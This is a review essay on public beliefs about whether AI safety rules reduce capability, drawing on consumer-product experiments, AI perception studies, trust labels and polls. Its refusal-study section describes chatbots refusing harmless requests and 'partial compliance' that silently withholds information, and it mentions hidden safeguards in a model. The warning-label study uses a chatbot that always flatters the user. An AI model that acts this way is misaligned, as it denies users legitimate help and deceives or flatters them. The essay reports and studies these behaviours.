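A small field study supports the first reading. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, researchers put two bottles of hand sanitiser outside a business school cafeteria, one labelled eco-friendly and the other regular. When an observer was visible, 72% of users chose the eco-friendly bottle, but when the observer hid behind a pillar, 73% chose the regular one. Only 51 people used either bottle, and those who came by while the observer was hidden may have differed from the rest. If the finding is right, people who want to look responsible will overstate their preference for responsible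 products, and they might do the same when a pollster asks about safe AI.

The penalty shrinks when people have better information about strength. In an experiment with car tyres, 281 students rated from 1 to 9 how durable the average American would think a tyre was. When the manufacturer guaranteed only that the tyre was available locally, the conventional tyre scored 6.31 and the sustainable one 3.85. When the manufacturer guaranteed that it was strong, the scores were 7.61 and 6.00. The strength guarantee cut the gap by about a third, from 2.46 points to 1.61. A safety label may harm an AI model's reputation less if it comes with published test scores, and perhaps less still among people who already use the model every day.

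### Improving a product on purpose

Luchs and colleagues attribute the penalty to what people associate with ethical products, while Newman, Gorlin and Dhar (2014), in *When Going Green Backfires*, attribute it to what people think the company did. They found that people were less willing to buy a green product when the company had intended to make it greener than when the same improvement was a side effect.

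*Communicating Eco-Friendly Benefits* (2016), the researchers' later summary, describes the main experiment. Every participant read that a cleaning product was significantly better for the environment than its competitors. One group also read that the company had intended this, a second read that it was unintended, and a third read nothing about the company's aims. Participants who thought the benefit was accidental expected a better product and were more willing to buy it. Those who thought it was deliberate believed that the company had taken more resources away from quality. George Newman told Yale Alumni Magazine that people assume companies that make something better in one way are "taking it away from another dimension."

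The people who heard nothing about the company's aims responded much like those who read that the improvement was deliberate. They evidently assumed that green products are green on purpose, so the suspicion is the default. When the company said that it had set out to improve both the environment and quality, ratings stayed about as low as before. The tyre guarantee worked better, perhaps because it was a promise about the product, whereas the company in this experiment described only its intentions.

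The effect disappeared from quality ratings among people who cared strongly about the environment, and it reversed when the benefit lay outside the product. Participants were keener to buy from a company that had chosen to make a fair trade agreement with its overseas workers than from one whose workers had gained through something the company hadn't planned, such as new local regulations. Treating workers fairly doesn't change what is in the product, so buyers had less reason to worry about quality and could admire the company's choice.

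That last result is hard to reconcile with Norwegian experiments on packaging. In an article for the LSE's business blog, Jørgensen, Pedersen and Skard describe making real bottles of body lotion and drain opener in three versions: a regular one, one labelled as having natural ingredients and one labelled as having recycled packaging. Across four experiments, people expected natural ingredients to make the lotion better and the drain opener weaker. They also expected the drain opener to work less well when only the packaging was labelled as recycled. In a field study, people poured out more drain opener when its label said it was sustainable, presumably because they expected it to be weaker.

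Recycled packaging counted against the drain opener, even though a bottle can't dilute what is inside it. If people reasoned only about ingredients, as the fair trade result might suggest, the packaging should have made no difference. They may have thought that the company had spent its money on bottles instead of chemistry, which would fit Newman's account, or the word "recycled" may have made the product sound weak, which would fit the account Luchs and colleagues give. Skard, Jørgensen and Pedersen distinguish green features of the product itself from peripheral ones, and their drain opener result suggests that making the green feature peripheral protects gentle products more than strong ones. Recycled packaging neither improved nor worsened people's view of the lotion.

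### How large the penalty is now

The largest retest, *Is Sustainability a Liability?* (Chernev, Blair and colleagues, 2025), adapted scenarios from the earlier research and presented them to more than 6,500 people. It found that the penalty for sustainable products was very small and unlikely to matter in practice. There was a modest penalty for products that people buy for their strength, while products bought for gentleness sometimes benefited. These results support the direction of the earlier findings, but not the large losses a company might have expected after reading the 2010 experiments.

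Chernev and colleagues argue that beliefs have changed since the earlier work. They compared word associations in Google News up to 2013 with those in Wikipedia up to 2021, and found a weaker link between sustainability and poor performance in the later text. I find this part less convincing than the experiments, because news articles and an encyclopaedia would describe products differently even in the same year. But shoppers have certainly had more chance to try green products, and it is natural to stop worrying about a detergent after using it successfully for years. Kellogg Insight, in *Are Customers Skeptical of Eco-friendly Products?*, cites an estimate that the share of sustainably marketed consumer goods has grown seven times faster than that of conventional ones.

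The difference could also be due to the original studies' small samples, even if beliefs did not change. The shampoo, detergent and sanitiser studies each had between 51 and 143 usable participants, and small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects. Chernev's position has also changed considerably since his early work on trade-offs. In *When Sustainability is Not a Liability*, Chernev and Blair (2021) had already argued that the moral appeal of a sustainable product can produce a halo effect.

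### What the two inferences predict for AI rules

A safety requirement has two of the features that encourage compensatory inferences. Legislators impose it deliberately, so nobody can present the extra safety as an unintended by-product of making a better model. Compliance also takes engineers and money that people can easily imagine the company spending on something else. If Newman's account is right, people who hear about a testing law should expect somewhat weaker models. A duty to report accidents might not raise this suspicion, because it doesn't change the model, just as fair trade doesn't change a detergent. But it might raise the suspicion anyway, as the recycled bottle did.

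People's expectations should also depend on how they plan to use the AI. A programmer who wants an AI agent to get the job done may expect a safety rule to weaken it, as a buyer might expect a greener drain opener to be weaker. A parent choosing a reading tutor for a six-year-old is more like someone buying baby shampoo, and may think the rule makes the tutor better at its job. The comparison with household goods is limited, because safety doesn't always mean gentleness. A tyre that doesn't burst is both stronger and safer, and an AI agent that doesn't delete the wrong files is both more useful and less dangerous. People who think of AI safety as reliability therefore have little reason to expect it to reduce performance, while people who think of it as refusals have more.

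The hazard experiments predict that a rule will make AI seem more beneficial if it convinces people that AI has become less risky. It may well not, because governments don't usually order tests of harmless things, so news of a safety law might instead persuade people that AI is more dangerous than they had realised. AI would then seem less beneficial, as it did in the replication, where high-risk texts lowered judged benefit by a full point. A campaign that emphasises catastrophe to win support for a law could therefore make people think less of AI's benefits, even if nobody believes that the law itself reduces them.

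Even a real compensatory inference need not reduce support for a rule. In the simple model of support, v is the value a person puts on reducing risk and w is how much they mind losing capability. If a message raises the expected risk reduction by Δr and the expected capability loss by Δc, support changes by

Δsupport = v × Δr − w × Δc

Suppose that v = 1 and w = 0.5, and that a person expects an extra 0.1 of risk reduction. If she also infers an extra 0.1 of capability loss, her support still rises by 0.05. It falls only if the extra loss she infers is more than twice the extra safety. If she instead makes a halo inference and expects 0.1 less capability loss, her support rises by 0.15. Similarly, in the car shampoo experiment, people still favoured the ethical brand (6.13 on a scale with a midpoint of 5) even when they valued strength.

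None of these studies measured support for a law, and shopping differs from lawmaking in a way that affects whether people infer a trade-off. A shopper who sees an ethical detergent beside an ordinary one can easily wonder whether the ethical one cleans less well. A safety requirement applies to every developer in the country, so it leaves no unregulated domestic model for comparison. People who still suspect a trade-off must compare the regulated models with last year's, or with those of a foreign company that the law doesn't cover.

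## Experiments on AI: whether a safer system is judged less capable

Research on household products and power stations can only suggest what people infer about AI. In experiments on AI itself, people who read about an imaginary system expected a moral AI to be intelligent as well, which is a halo inference. But people rate a chatbot as far less helpful when it refuses a request. These findings seem to have opposite implications for how people would view safety rules, though none of the experiments included questions about a law.

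### Moral machines seem more intelligent

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine preregistered studies of 3,895 people, most of them British. Participants read about an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or, for comparison, an imaginary man called Tom. In most of the studies, intelligence meant the ability to reason, learn, understand the world and solve problems. Morality meant making morally good decisions, caring about others' welfare and avoiding harm to them.

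In Study 1a, each of the 695 participants read one description, which said that experts had tested OmegaAI (or Tom) and found extremely high intelligence, very low intelligence, extremely high morality or very low morality. Participants had to assume that the experts were right. They then rated from 1 to 7 how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected OmegaAI (or Tom) to be. The study used a between-subjects design, comparing the ratings of people who read different descriptions.

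Study 1b used what the researchers call an augmentation design. Its 739 participants rated an agent that was low in either intelligence or morality, read that a breakthrough had drastically raised that trait, and then rated the agent again. OmegaAI's breakthrough was in machine learning, and Tom's was a pill.

The moral upgrade raised intelligence ratings by 0.55 points on the seven-point scale. It should have lowered them if people thought that an AI's goodness came at the expense of its abilities. The rise was 0.44 points larger for OmegaAI than for Tom. Tom appears to be the baseline in the statistical model, in which case OmegaAI's rating rose by about a full point (0.55 + 0.44 = 0.99). People in Study 1a also expected the highly moral agents to be more intelligent than the immoral ones.

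This is the most direct evidence against a general belief that good AI must be weak AI, but the definition of morality makes it less decisive. The definition included knowing the right thing to do, which is partly an intellectual ability, so participants had learned something about OmegaAI's intellect as well as its intentions. The study also compared a machine with very low morality to one with very high morality. A testing law wouldn't produce so large a change, though it might make a model somewhat less likely to cause harm.

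The breakthrough could also have influenced the ratings in Study 1b, since people may reasonably think that engineers who can suddenly make an AI moral have built a more advanced AI. A legal duty to test a model would not suggest the same technical progress. This can't explain the ratings in Study 1a, which mentioned no breakthrough.

### Expecting intelligence to bring safety

People also inferred morality from intelligence. When OmegaAI became more intelligent, its morality rating rose by about 1.1 points, while Tom's rose by only 0.2. Myers and Everett doubt that a simple halo effect explains their results, because it should have raised both ratings about equally. People may find it easy to imagine a clever but selfish man, but think that a machine can learn right from wrong only by reasoning.

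Three further studies tested which kind of morality people expect from greater intelligence. The researchers now defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgment) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). In Study 2b, greater intelligence raised expected moral competence by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. It raised expected moral motivation by 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI.

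A more intelligent AI would plausibly understand moral norms better, but it is much less clear that it would care more about following them. According to the orthogonality thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Myers and Everett do not assume that the thesis is true, and they acknowledge that today's more capable models tend to match human moral judgments better. They attribute this mainly to deliberate safety training. Someone who credits intelligence instead would be roughly right about current models, though for the wrong reason, and would misjudge a powerful model whose developer had skipped that training.

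This could weaken support for safety rules even among people who think the rules have no effect on capability. In the simple model of support, a person with v = 1 and w = 0.5 who expects a rule to reduce risk by 0.3 and cause no capability loss has a support of +0.3. If she then decides that the next generation of AI will be intelligent enough to behave well without a law, she might expect the rule to reduce risk by only 0.1. Her support would then fall to +0.1, even though she still expects no capability loss.

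Believing in a trade-off would lower her support further. Suppose an opponent of the rule persuades her that it will delay more intelligent models, and she expects a capability loss of 0.2. Her support falls to zero (0.1 − 0.1). Since she thinks more intelligent models are safer, she might also count the delay as a loss of safety and oppose the rule. Myers and Everett raise a simpler form of this worry, that people who expect intelligence to make AI safe may not demand the work that actually makes it safe.

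Their results on danger give some reason to doubt that the effect would be large. Higher intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four of the nine studies, less dangerous in two, and made no clear difference in the other three. In Study 3, people rated how much they expected each trait to change, and they expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous as it became more intelligent. People seem to associate greater intelligence with both better intentions and a greater ability to do harm. Those who focus mainly on the harm might want more regulation as AI improves. The studies did not measure support for rules, so they can't show which reaction matters more politically.

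### What people think of a chatbot that refuses

Most people who encounter AI safety in daily life encounter it when a chatbot declines to answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to play the part of users. Each participant asked four chatbots two questions each, for a total of 3,840 rated exchanges. Every question came with a stated purpose. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or might want to turn the jokes into something offensive.

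GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written the replies in advance, using five strategies:

- A direct refusal declines and says nothing more.
- An explanation-based refusal gives the reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related, safer information.
- Partial compliance gives a general answer that seems cooperative but leaves out anything specific enough to act on, and doesn't mention that it is holding back.
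- Full compliance answers the question.

Each participant received four full answers and one reply of each other kind. For half the participants, the chatbots refused the malicious requests and answered the innocent ones, and for the other half they did the reverse. After each exchange, participants rated the reply from 1 to 7 on several measures. The averages below are derived from the published regression results.

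| Response | Helpful | Would use again | Frustrating | Ethically appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.28 | 3.41 | 5.34 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 3.24 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.30 | 3.30 | 4.61 | 4.51 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.51 | 5.15 | 3.60 |

Every strategy except full compliance made the chatbot seem less helpful. A direct refusal lowered the rating by 3.68 points, and partial compliance lowered it by 1.42. People were also much less willing to use a chatbot again after a direct refusal, so developers have a commercial reason to care about how their models refuse.

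The user's purpose hardly affected how helpful people found a direct refusal, which scored about 1.7 when the purpose was innocent and 1.8 when it was malicious. Zheng and colleagues conclude that purpose hardly mattered, but their coefficients imply that it raised the refusal's rating for ethical appropriateness from about 3.1 when innocent to 4.1 when malicious. Participants could evidently find a reply useless for their assigned purpose and still think it somewhat justified.

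The role-play makes the helpfulness ratings hard to interpret. Participants rated how well the reply served the stated purpose, so someone playing a fraudster should give a refusal a low score even if she personally approves of it. The researchers also could not check whether people stayed in their roles. Participants had no real deadline or need for the answer, so actual users might be more frustrated than they were.

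The questions also seemed harmless, such as how vaccines work, what the benefits of a balanced diet are and how to light a fire without matches. A chatbot that won't explain a balanced diet seems broken, whatever the user's hidden intent. The experiment is better evidence about refusals of harmless requests than about refusals to help build a weapon, so it probably overstates how much people dislike well-targeted safeguards. Developers have made some recent models less likely to refuse harmless requests, so users may also see such refusals less often than the participants did.

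Partial compliance conceals the safeguard, and the ratings don't capture how badly people might react if they found out. AI researchers reacted badly when they learned that Anthropic had built hidden limits into Claude Fable 5. Someone who gets a vague answer may also decide that the model doesn't know much, without suspecting a safeguard, whereas someone who gets an explained refusal knows what blocked the answer. An explanation may therefore make a user less annoyed with the chatbot but more convinced that safety reduces its usefulness. The experiment did not test this, because it never asked participants how capable they thought the chatbot was or why they thought it had held back.

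Developers' own training methods may be making safeguards more annoying than they need to be. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. They also tested six reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and these often ranked partial compliance last among the refusal strategies. If bad experiences with refusals do make users think that safety reduces usefulness, part of the cause is a design choice that no law requires.

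### Character, safeguards and laws

People can admire a moral AI and dislike a refusal without contradicting themselves, because intelligence is an ability, while helpfulness depends on whether the system uses that ability for the person asking. A patient may think her doctor is brilliant and still be annoyed that he refused to prescribe an antibiotic. She could sincerely rate him high for intelligence and low for helpfulness. Myers and Everett measured something like perceived intelligence, and Zheng and colleagues measured something like perceived helpfulness.

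The participants were also judging different things. OmegaAI's morality was part of its character, and a good character need not obstruct users. People could imagine OmegaAI helping nearly everyone and turning down only requests that they would turn down themselves. A refusal comes from a safeguard, which users notice mainly when it stops them. Most users don't see safeguards stop other people from doing harm, so their experience with chatbots gives them much better evidence of the drawbacks of safeguards than of the benefits.

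A safety requirement is different again, because it applies to the developer. A testing law might lead a company to add filters, train the model to have better judgment, or fix faults that customers also wanted fixed. People's expectations of the product may depend on which of these they picture, which gives opponents of the law a reason to describe a chatbot that won't answer questions and supporters a reason to describe an AI that people can rely on.

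Complaints from real users have the same limitation as the role-play. The biologists and AI researchers who objected to Fable 5's safeguards were describing an obstacle to their own work, and people whose work goes smoothly seldom write to say so. Their complaints are therefore poor evidence of how many people think safeguards make AI worse. They are also poor evidence of whether the users who complain would oppose a law, since a biologist might want Anthropic to improve its filter and also want the government to test every model for its ability to help make a pathogen.

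### Safety labels and certificates

A certificate is more like a legal requirement than a refusal is, because people learn that an AI has met a standard without seeing anything it won't do. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a "trustworthy AI" label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. The increase in intended use came mainly through cognitive trust, people's judgment of the system's competence and reliability. If people had inferred that a more trustworthy system was less capable, the label would have lowered that judgment. Labels that spelled out the principles behind the certificate had a stronger effect than plain ones.

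Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a multi-level label, coloured like a traffic light, by showing 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. The higher the level on the label, the more people trusted the product, the more they intended to use it and the more they thought it was worth. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a mid-level one. If people thought more trustworthy products worked less well, this did not make them want to pay less.

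But "trustworthy" covers more than safety. The European framework that Almeida and colleagues draw on requires trustworthy AI to be robust as well as lawful and ethical. Robustness is close to performance, so people may partly read a "trustworthy" label as evidence that the product works. A certificate showing only that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks might not make people see the model as any more competent.

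Other experiments have found little or no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. The adviser was either a human or an AI called FinBot. FinBot came in three versions: one with no assurance, one with a certificate from TÜV (an organisation Germans know for its car inspections), and one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

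| FinBot | Trust (1–5) | Dependability (1–7) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | 4.43 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 4.45 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically proven | 3.04 | 4.41 | €56,020 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The weak result for the certificate is unsurprising, because the description warned that it did not ensure FinBot worked correctly. The result for the proof is more informative, because the proof promised correct results and people still found that FinBot no more dependable than the one with no assurance. Learning how the investment had turned out did change their ratings. The results also show no sign of a safety penalty, since people did not trust the certified or proven versions significantly less or give them less money.

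Who issues the label may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. A government certificate could easily work the same way, making a model seem better to people who trust the regulator but not to those who distrust it. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports that labels can ease worries about privacy but are less effective at easing worries about performance.

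Some laws would require a warning instead of a certificate, and warnings seem to slightly affect how well people think an AI performs. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no banner above the chat, some saw one saying only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The strongest version of the warning added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

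The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. Both explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, and the stronger one also lowered the perceived quality of its answers by 0.14. Both effects are below 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. Every group used the same chatbot, so the wording of a safety notice can make an AI seem a little less capable without changing what it can do. This isn't evidence of a compensatory inference, because people who read the warnings learned of a fault and thought slightly less of the product, much as people who read bad news about nuclear power saw fewer benefits in it.

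A label can also change how people see products that don't have one. Almeida and colleagues found that after people had seen a certified system, they had less cognitive trust in an uncertified one and less intention to use it. If a government certified every domestic model, customers might see uncertified foreign AI as less competent, even if it was just as capable.

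## Surveys of what people think rules do to AI progress and national standing

None of the experiments on AI asked about a law, but a survey easily could. It could ask, "If companies had to pass a government test before releasing new AI, would American AI in five years be more capable, less capable or about the same?" It could also ask whether the test would help or hurt the country's position against China. Pollsters have almost never asked either question, so nobody knows what share of the public in any country believes that safety rules make AI less capable, or whether that share is growing. This limits every claim about how the belief affects support for rules.

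### Questions that come close

The closest American evidence comes from people's reactions to the argument that rules hurt innovation. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 US adults in July and August 2025. Respondents read a briefing on several proposals in Congress, then arguments for and against them. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions, for example in hiring or healthcare, to pass a government test before use. The opposing arguments included "being so cautious will hurt innovation" and the claim that companies can deal with risks faster than the government. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the opposing arguments convincing, but larger majorities of 77% to 84% found the supporting ones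 convincing, and 79% favoured the test.

If 59% of the sample found the innovation argument convincing and 79% favoured the test, at least 38% did both (59 + 79 − 100). So nearly two-thirds of those who found the argument convincing, and probably more, wanted the test anyway.

People can find an argument convincing without believing it, though. By the same arithmetic, at least 36% of respondents found arguments on both sides convincing. The survey also supplied the argument, so it doesn't measure how many people would have thought of it themselves. One supporter of the rules wrote that AI programs "must be functioning to their best ability beforehand." They seem to have seen the test as a way to get a better product, in which case there may be no trade-off to accept.

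The polling firm Forsa telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over in Germany in June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. It asked whether they thought the EU's rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used the survey to build a Bayesian network, a statistical model that estimates how likely one answer is given a person's other answers. In the model, 93.4% of people who think the EU rules are not strict enough support legal requirements for AI, compared with 72.9% of those who think the rules are too strict.

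One German might call the rules too strict because they would hold back her company, and another because he dislikes Brussels. The answer is therefore only a rough sign that someone believes in the trade-off between safety rules and capability. It is also unclear which opinion came first. Even if the belief does lower support, much support appears to remain, because nearly three-quarters of these critics wanted some legal requirements.

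ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports that 56% of more than 2,000 UK adults wanted policymakers to move cautiously before making new AI laws, to avoid unintended consequences. ITIF is a think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation, so it may have had slower innovation in mind. But respondents could equally have been thinking of a law that protected big companies or missed the real danger. Even so, 76% favoured immediately introducing clear labels for AI-generated content, and 70% wanted companies to be legally accountable for harm.

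### Whether rules would make people readier to use AI

Some people may instead believe that rules help AI to spread, because people will use it more readily once somebody has checked it. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of 3,513 UK residents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, conducted before the release of ChatGPT. Most also said they would be more comfortable if they could appeal against an AI's decision (65%) or get more information about how it was made (61%). The Tony Blair Institute similarly connects comfort with AI to safeguards such as data security and human oversight, and treats public trust as a way to speed up adoption.

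However, being comfortable with AI under rules doesn't show what people think those rules do to progress. A patient might be happier to use a medical chatbot that had passed a government test, and also expect the test to delay the next version by a year. Comfort isn't the same as support for a law either. *UK Compass*, a report on British opinion by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, cites the rise from 62% to 72% as growing support for AI regulation, but the question was about comfort. Someone could feel safer under a law and still oppose it because they think it would hurt British companies.

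The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports on a survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll. Europeans' most common obstacle to using generative AI more was privacy and data protection (37%), which a law could address. In the same survey, 58% said they would switch to an EU-based digital provider even at a slightly higher price, mainly for greater security and reliability and better protection of personal data. If they would actually switch, a reputation for strict protection could help European companies compete. But people often say they would pay more than they actually do, and the question was about digital providers in general, not AI developers under a safety law.

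### Too much regulation or too little

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, found that few think the government has regulated AI too much. This suggests that not many people both believe existing rules are holding AI back and mind that they are.

| Group | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 68% | 22% | 8% |
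| Democrats | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Independents | 61% | 30% | 10% |
| Republicans | 58% | 31% | 9% |
| Heavy AI users | 63% | 29% | 6% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 71% | 15% | 13% |

Only 6% of heavy users complained of overregulation, compared with 13% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Heavy users are the most likely to have met refusals and filters, so they should have complained the most if such experiences taught people that rules ruin AI. The gap is uncertain, because the group that had not used AI had only 253 members. Heavy users may also blame refusals on companies rather than on the government, which has required few of them.

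The question is about what the government has done so far, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety. Someone could therefore answer "too little" and still expect a strict new law to slow AI considerably. The 8% roughly indicates how many people think current rules do more harm than good, but not how many expect future rules to reduce capability.

Some people also doubt that the government would regulate well. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of US adults said they trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. Such doubt could lead people to expect less safety from a law, and perhaps also to expect it to hold AI back more, since an incompetent regulator might block useful products and let dangerous ones through. But people who distrust the government can still want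 regulation. In the December 2025 survey behind *UK Compass*, 80% distrusted the UK government's ability to control AI and 85% wanted stronger laws to make it safe, so at least 65% held both views.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that local officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023 as AI advanced, with differences between the parties. It also found that 62% expected AI to help American innovation, so many officials must have expected this benefit and still wanted the government to regulate AI.

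Officials appear more hopeful about AI than the public, though the available survey questions differ. In early 2026, only 19% of adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy, while 57% expected one on medical research. Officials who expect a great deal from AI would see a greater loss if rules slowed it down, so the argument that rules reduce capability might matter more to them than to voters, but these surveys did not test that.

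### The pace of AI and the purpose of rules

The best-known figures in this area measure opinion on the speed of AI development. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. *UK Compass* found similar views in Britain, where 65% said too fast and 2% said too slow.

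These answers suggest whether people would mind a delay, but not whether they think rules cause one. One person who says "too fast" may want a testing law because she expects it to slow AI development. Another may think companies will get around any law and continue at the same speed. Since so few people want AI to go faster, opponents of rules probably can't win over many by warning of delay alone.

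People can want caution about AI and still support developing it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and asked how far they agreed that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it. With other attitudes and background held constant, each extra point of agreement on the seven-point scale was associated with only 0.07 points less support for developing AI further, also on a seven-point scale. Support would therefore be 0.42 points lower among people who completely agreed than among those who completely disagreed.

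A second item measured agreement that Silicon Valley's innovators should be free to innovate while planning intelligently for side effects. Each additional point of agreement was associated with 0.38 points more support for AI development. This result is hard to interpret because the item combines freedom with the careful planning that supporters of regulation want. Both items also measure what people think scientists and companies should do, so a person who agrees that scientists should wait may expect waiting to make AI worse, improve it or only delay it.

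According to ITIF, a ban on new AI research was the only policy in the 2024 British survey that more people opposed than supported. It is also the policy that would most obviously slow progress. People may have opposed it for that reason, though some could have thought a ban unnecessary or impossible to enforce.

AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes an online survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025. Respondents chose the three aspects of life they most wanted AI regulation to protect. Human rights came first in every country. Economic well-being came second in four countries but ranked below national security in Denmark and the Netherlands.

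Technological innovation was also on the list, and was a fairly popular choice in Japan, South Africa and the United States. Those who chose it wanted regulation to protect innovation, so they probably didn't think that regulation always harms it. They may have wanted rules that protect inventors from larger companies, or they may have meant that regulators should be careful not to harm innovation. The question doesn't distinguish between these, but it lets people say that rules and innovation can go together.

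People in the six countries opposed letting companies develop AI without government restrictions, but they wanted the government to regulate only high-risk systems. They may have thought rules for low-risk systems would be a burden or a waste of effort. Many gave ambivalent answers. Japan was the only Asian country in the survey, and its results are a poor guide to the rest of the continent. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, notes that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans or the British. That optimism could make them mind a loss of capability more, but it doesn't show whether they expect rules to cause one.

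### Wanting to lead and fearing that rules will prevent it

Surveys about the importance of national leadership in AI don't show whether people think safety rules make a country less competitive, though they are easy to mistake for evidence of that belief. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) both asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI. Gallup asked something similar in 2025.

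| Survey | Sample | How important is US leadership? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 | 72% gave it at least 6 out of 10, and 37% gave it 10 |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | 79% said it was important to have more advanced AI than other countries |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

Surveys by RAND, AP-NORC and Pew Research Center all found that roughly three-quarters of Americans attach at least some importance to US leadership in AI. They give different impressions of how strongly people feel, mostly because they offered different answer choices. RAND concludes that Americans see winning the AI race as a top national priority, but its respondents never had to rank leadership against anything else. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control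 and protecting American workers. Democrats and Republicans agreed on the importance of these goals and of promoting innovation, but disagreed on competing with other countries. An argument about China may therefore divide the parties more than an argument about innovation. Pew found a similar split, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats calling US leadership extremely or very important.

Wanting to lead in AI gives people a reason to oppose a safety rule only if they expect the rule to put that lead at risk. Surveys about leadership don't measure that expectation, and at most they measure who respondents think is ahead.

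Few Americans think the United States is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were unsure. In the earlier Gallup survey, 22% thought the United States was falling behind other countries, 12% thought it was moving ahead and 34% thought it was keeping pace. People who think China is already ahead might conclude that the United States must avoid further delay. They might also notice that the United States had no strict AI law during the period when they believe it fell behind, and look for another cause.

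People who value the lead can also support a rule because they expect it to protect that lead. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2025) asked voters about mandatory cybersecurity requirements for AI companies. It told them that supporters say the requirements would protect vital systems from adversaries such as China, while opponents say they are burdensome and would deter innovation. Sixty-four percent agreed with the supporters, with almost no difference between the political parties.

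People may still want restraint even if they accept that it could help an enemy. The Program for Public Consultation asked about an international treaty to ban weapons that choose and fire on targets without human control. One argument against it was that limiting the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway. At least 60% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, yet 74% wanted the government to work towards it. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to measuring the belief that rules make a country less competitive, although a treaty, unlike a domestic safety law, is meant to bind other countries too.

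Small changes of wording can also produce very different answers about competition. Axios (2024) reports a poll in which three in five adults said AI would have a positive impact on the United States' ability to compete with other countries. A little over a year later, just 5% of respondents to the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey expected AI to have a positive impact on "U.S. competition with China", while 43% expected a negative one and 30% were unsure. A change in opinion of AI is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Many respondents probably took "competition with China" to mean a rivalry that AI could make more dangerous. The 43% is therefore not a reliable measure of how many Americans expect to lose to China, let alone how many expect to lose because of regulation.

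After adjusting for sex, education and age, RAND found that people more familiar with AI thought it more important for the United States to lead in AI. Familiarity made no clear difference to how much people worried about China leading, and RAND suggests that this worry comes from attitudes to China in general. If so, a warning that safety rules will help China could affect even people who know little about AI or the rules, because they would be responding mainly to the mention of China.

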